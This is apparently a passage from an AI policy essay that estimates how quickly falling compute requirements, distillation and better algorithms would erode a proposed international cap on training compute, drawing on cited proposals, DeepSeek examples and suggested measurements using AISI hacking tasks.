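How long a limit on training runs would stay useful depends largely on how fast the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP described earlier, along with monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, published a much higher catch-up estimate a month later. The table shows how long it would take for a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap to match one that uses 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods.

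| Assumption | Fall in compute per year | Time until the cap allows today's 10²⁶ FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 13 months | 1.9× | 7.2 years |
| The proposal's assumption | 3× | 4.2 years |
| MIRI's overall view | 20× | 1.5 years |
| MIRI's weighted mean | 60× | 1.1 years |

A secret project would have less compute, because the agreement would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. At half their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would perform about 2.5×10²³ FLOP in a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took 16 times that much compute. Better methods would close this gap in two and a half years if they reduced the compute needed by 3× a year, or in 11 months at 20× a year.

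The faster rates probably include a lot of distillation, and a cap would change which models developers can distil. Models above the limit already exist, and the agreement would let people keep using them, so developers under the cap could train on their outputs and approach today's frontier quickly. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from. A cap might therefore do little to stop today's hacking abilities from spreading, but much more to delay abilities that no model yet has.

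Regulators could try to stop developers from using distillation to get around compute limits. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes counting the compute used to train the teacher model as part of the distilled model's training compute. A student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would then exceed a 10²⁴ FLOP limit however little compute its own training used. This would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to find out where the training text came from as well as how many chips the developer used.

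Tillman, writing for Forethought, argues from scale dependence that a cap would hold for longer than Scher and colleagues assume and that new algorithms would be hard to suppress while compute grows. With the invented exponents used earlier, 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, the new method's advantage is only 1.8× when it has a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOP, which poor tuning could easily hide, but 100× when it has 10²⁴ FLOP. Delaying the discovery would also make it more disruptive, because developers would get the whole 100× at once.

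To support the claim about caps, researchers would need to measure how quickly methods improve at a fixed budget near the cap, on tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Those measurements don't exist, because the experiments so far tested text prediction at far smaller budgets.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues are less optimistic about hardware limits in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They accept that the largest past gains depended on compute, but argue that enough other gains work at any scale for models to keep improving under strict controls. Their main real-world example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained under US export controls. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better.

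DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that export controls don't stop a well-funded company from getting close to the frontier. It is weaker evidence about a compute cap, because DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, used about four times the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which suggests that the controls did slow the company down. The experiments in their paper, on very small models, support the claim that some improvement would continue, but not any particular rate of improvement in hacking or biology.

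Scher and colleagues chose a low limit on training in their treaty proposal because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. There may be no single scale, because the choice of training text also matters, as O'Brien and colleagues showed for biology.

Researchers could measure the rate that all these arguments depend on, at least for hacking. AISI has a fixed set of 70 short tasks for comparing models over time. Developers of open-weight models often publish the model's size and the amount of training text, which is enough to roughly estimate training compute. Each year, researchers could record the least training compute used for any model that solves a given task, with a separate list for models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. Models on the separate list would show how fast an existing capability spreads, and the others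 would show how long a compute cap might delay a new one.
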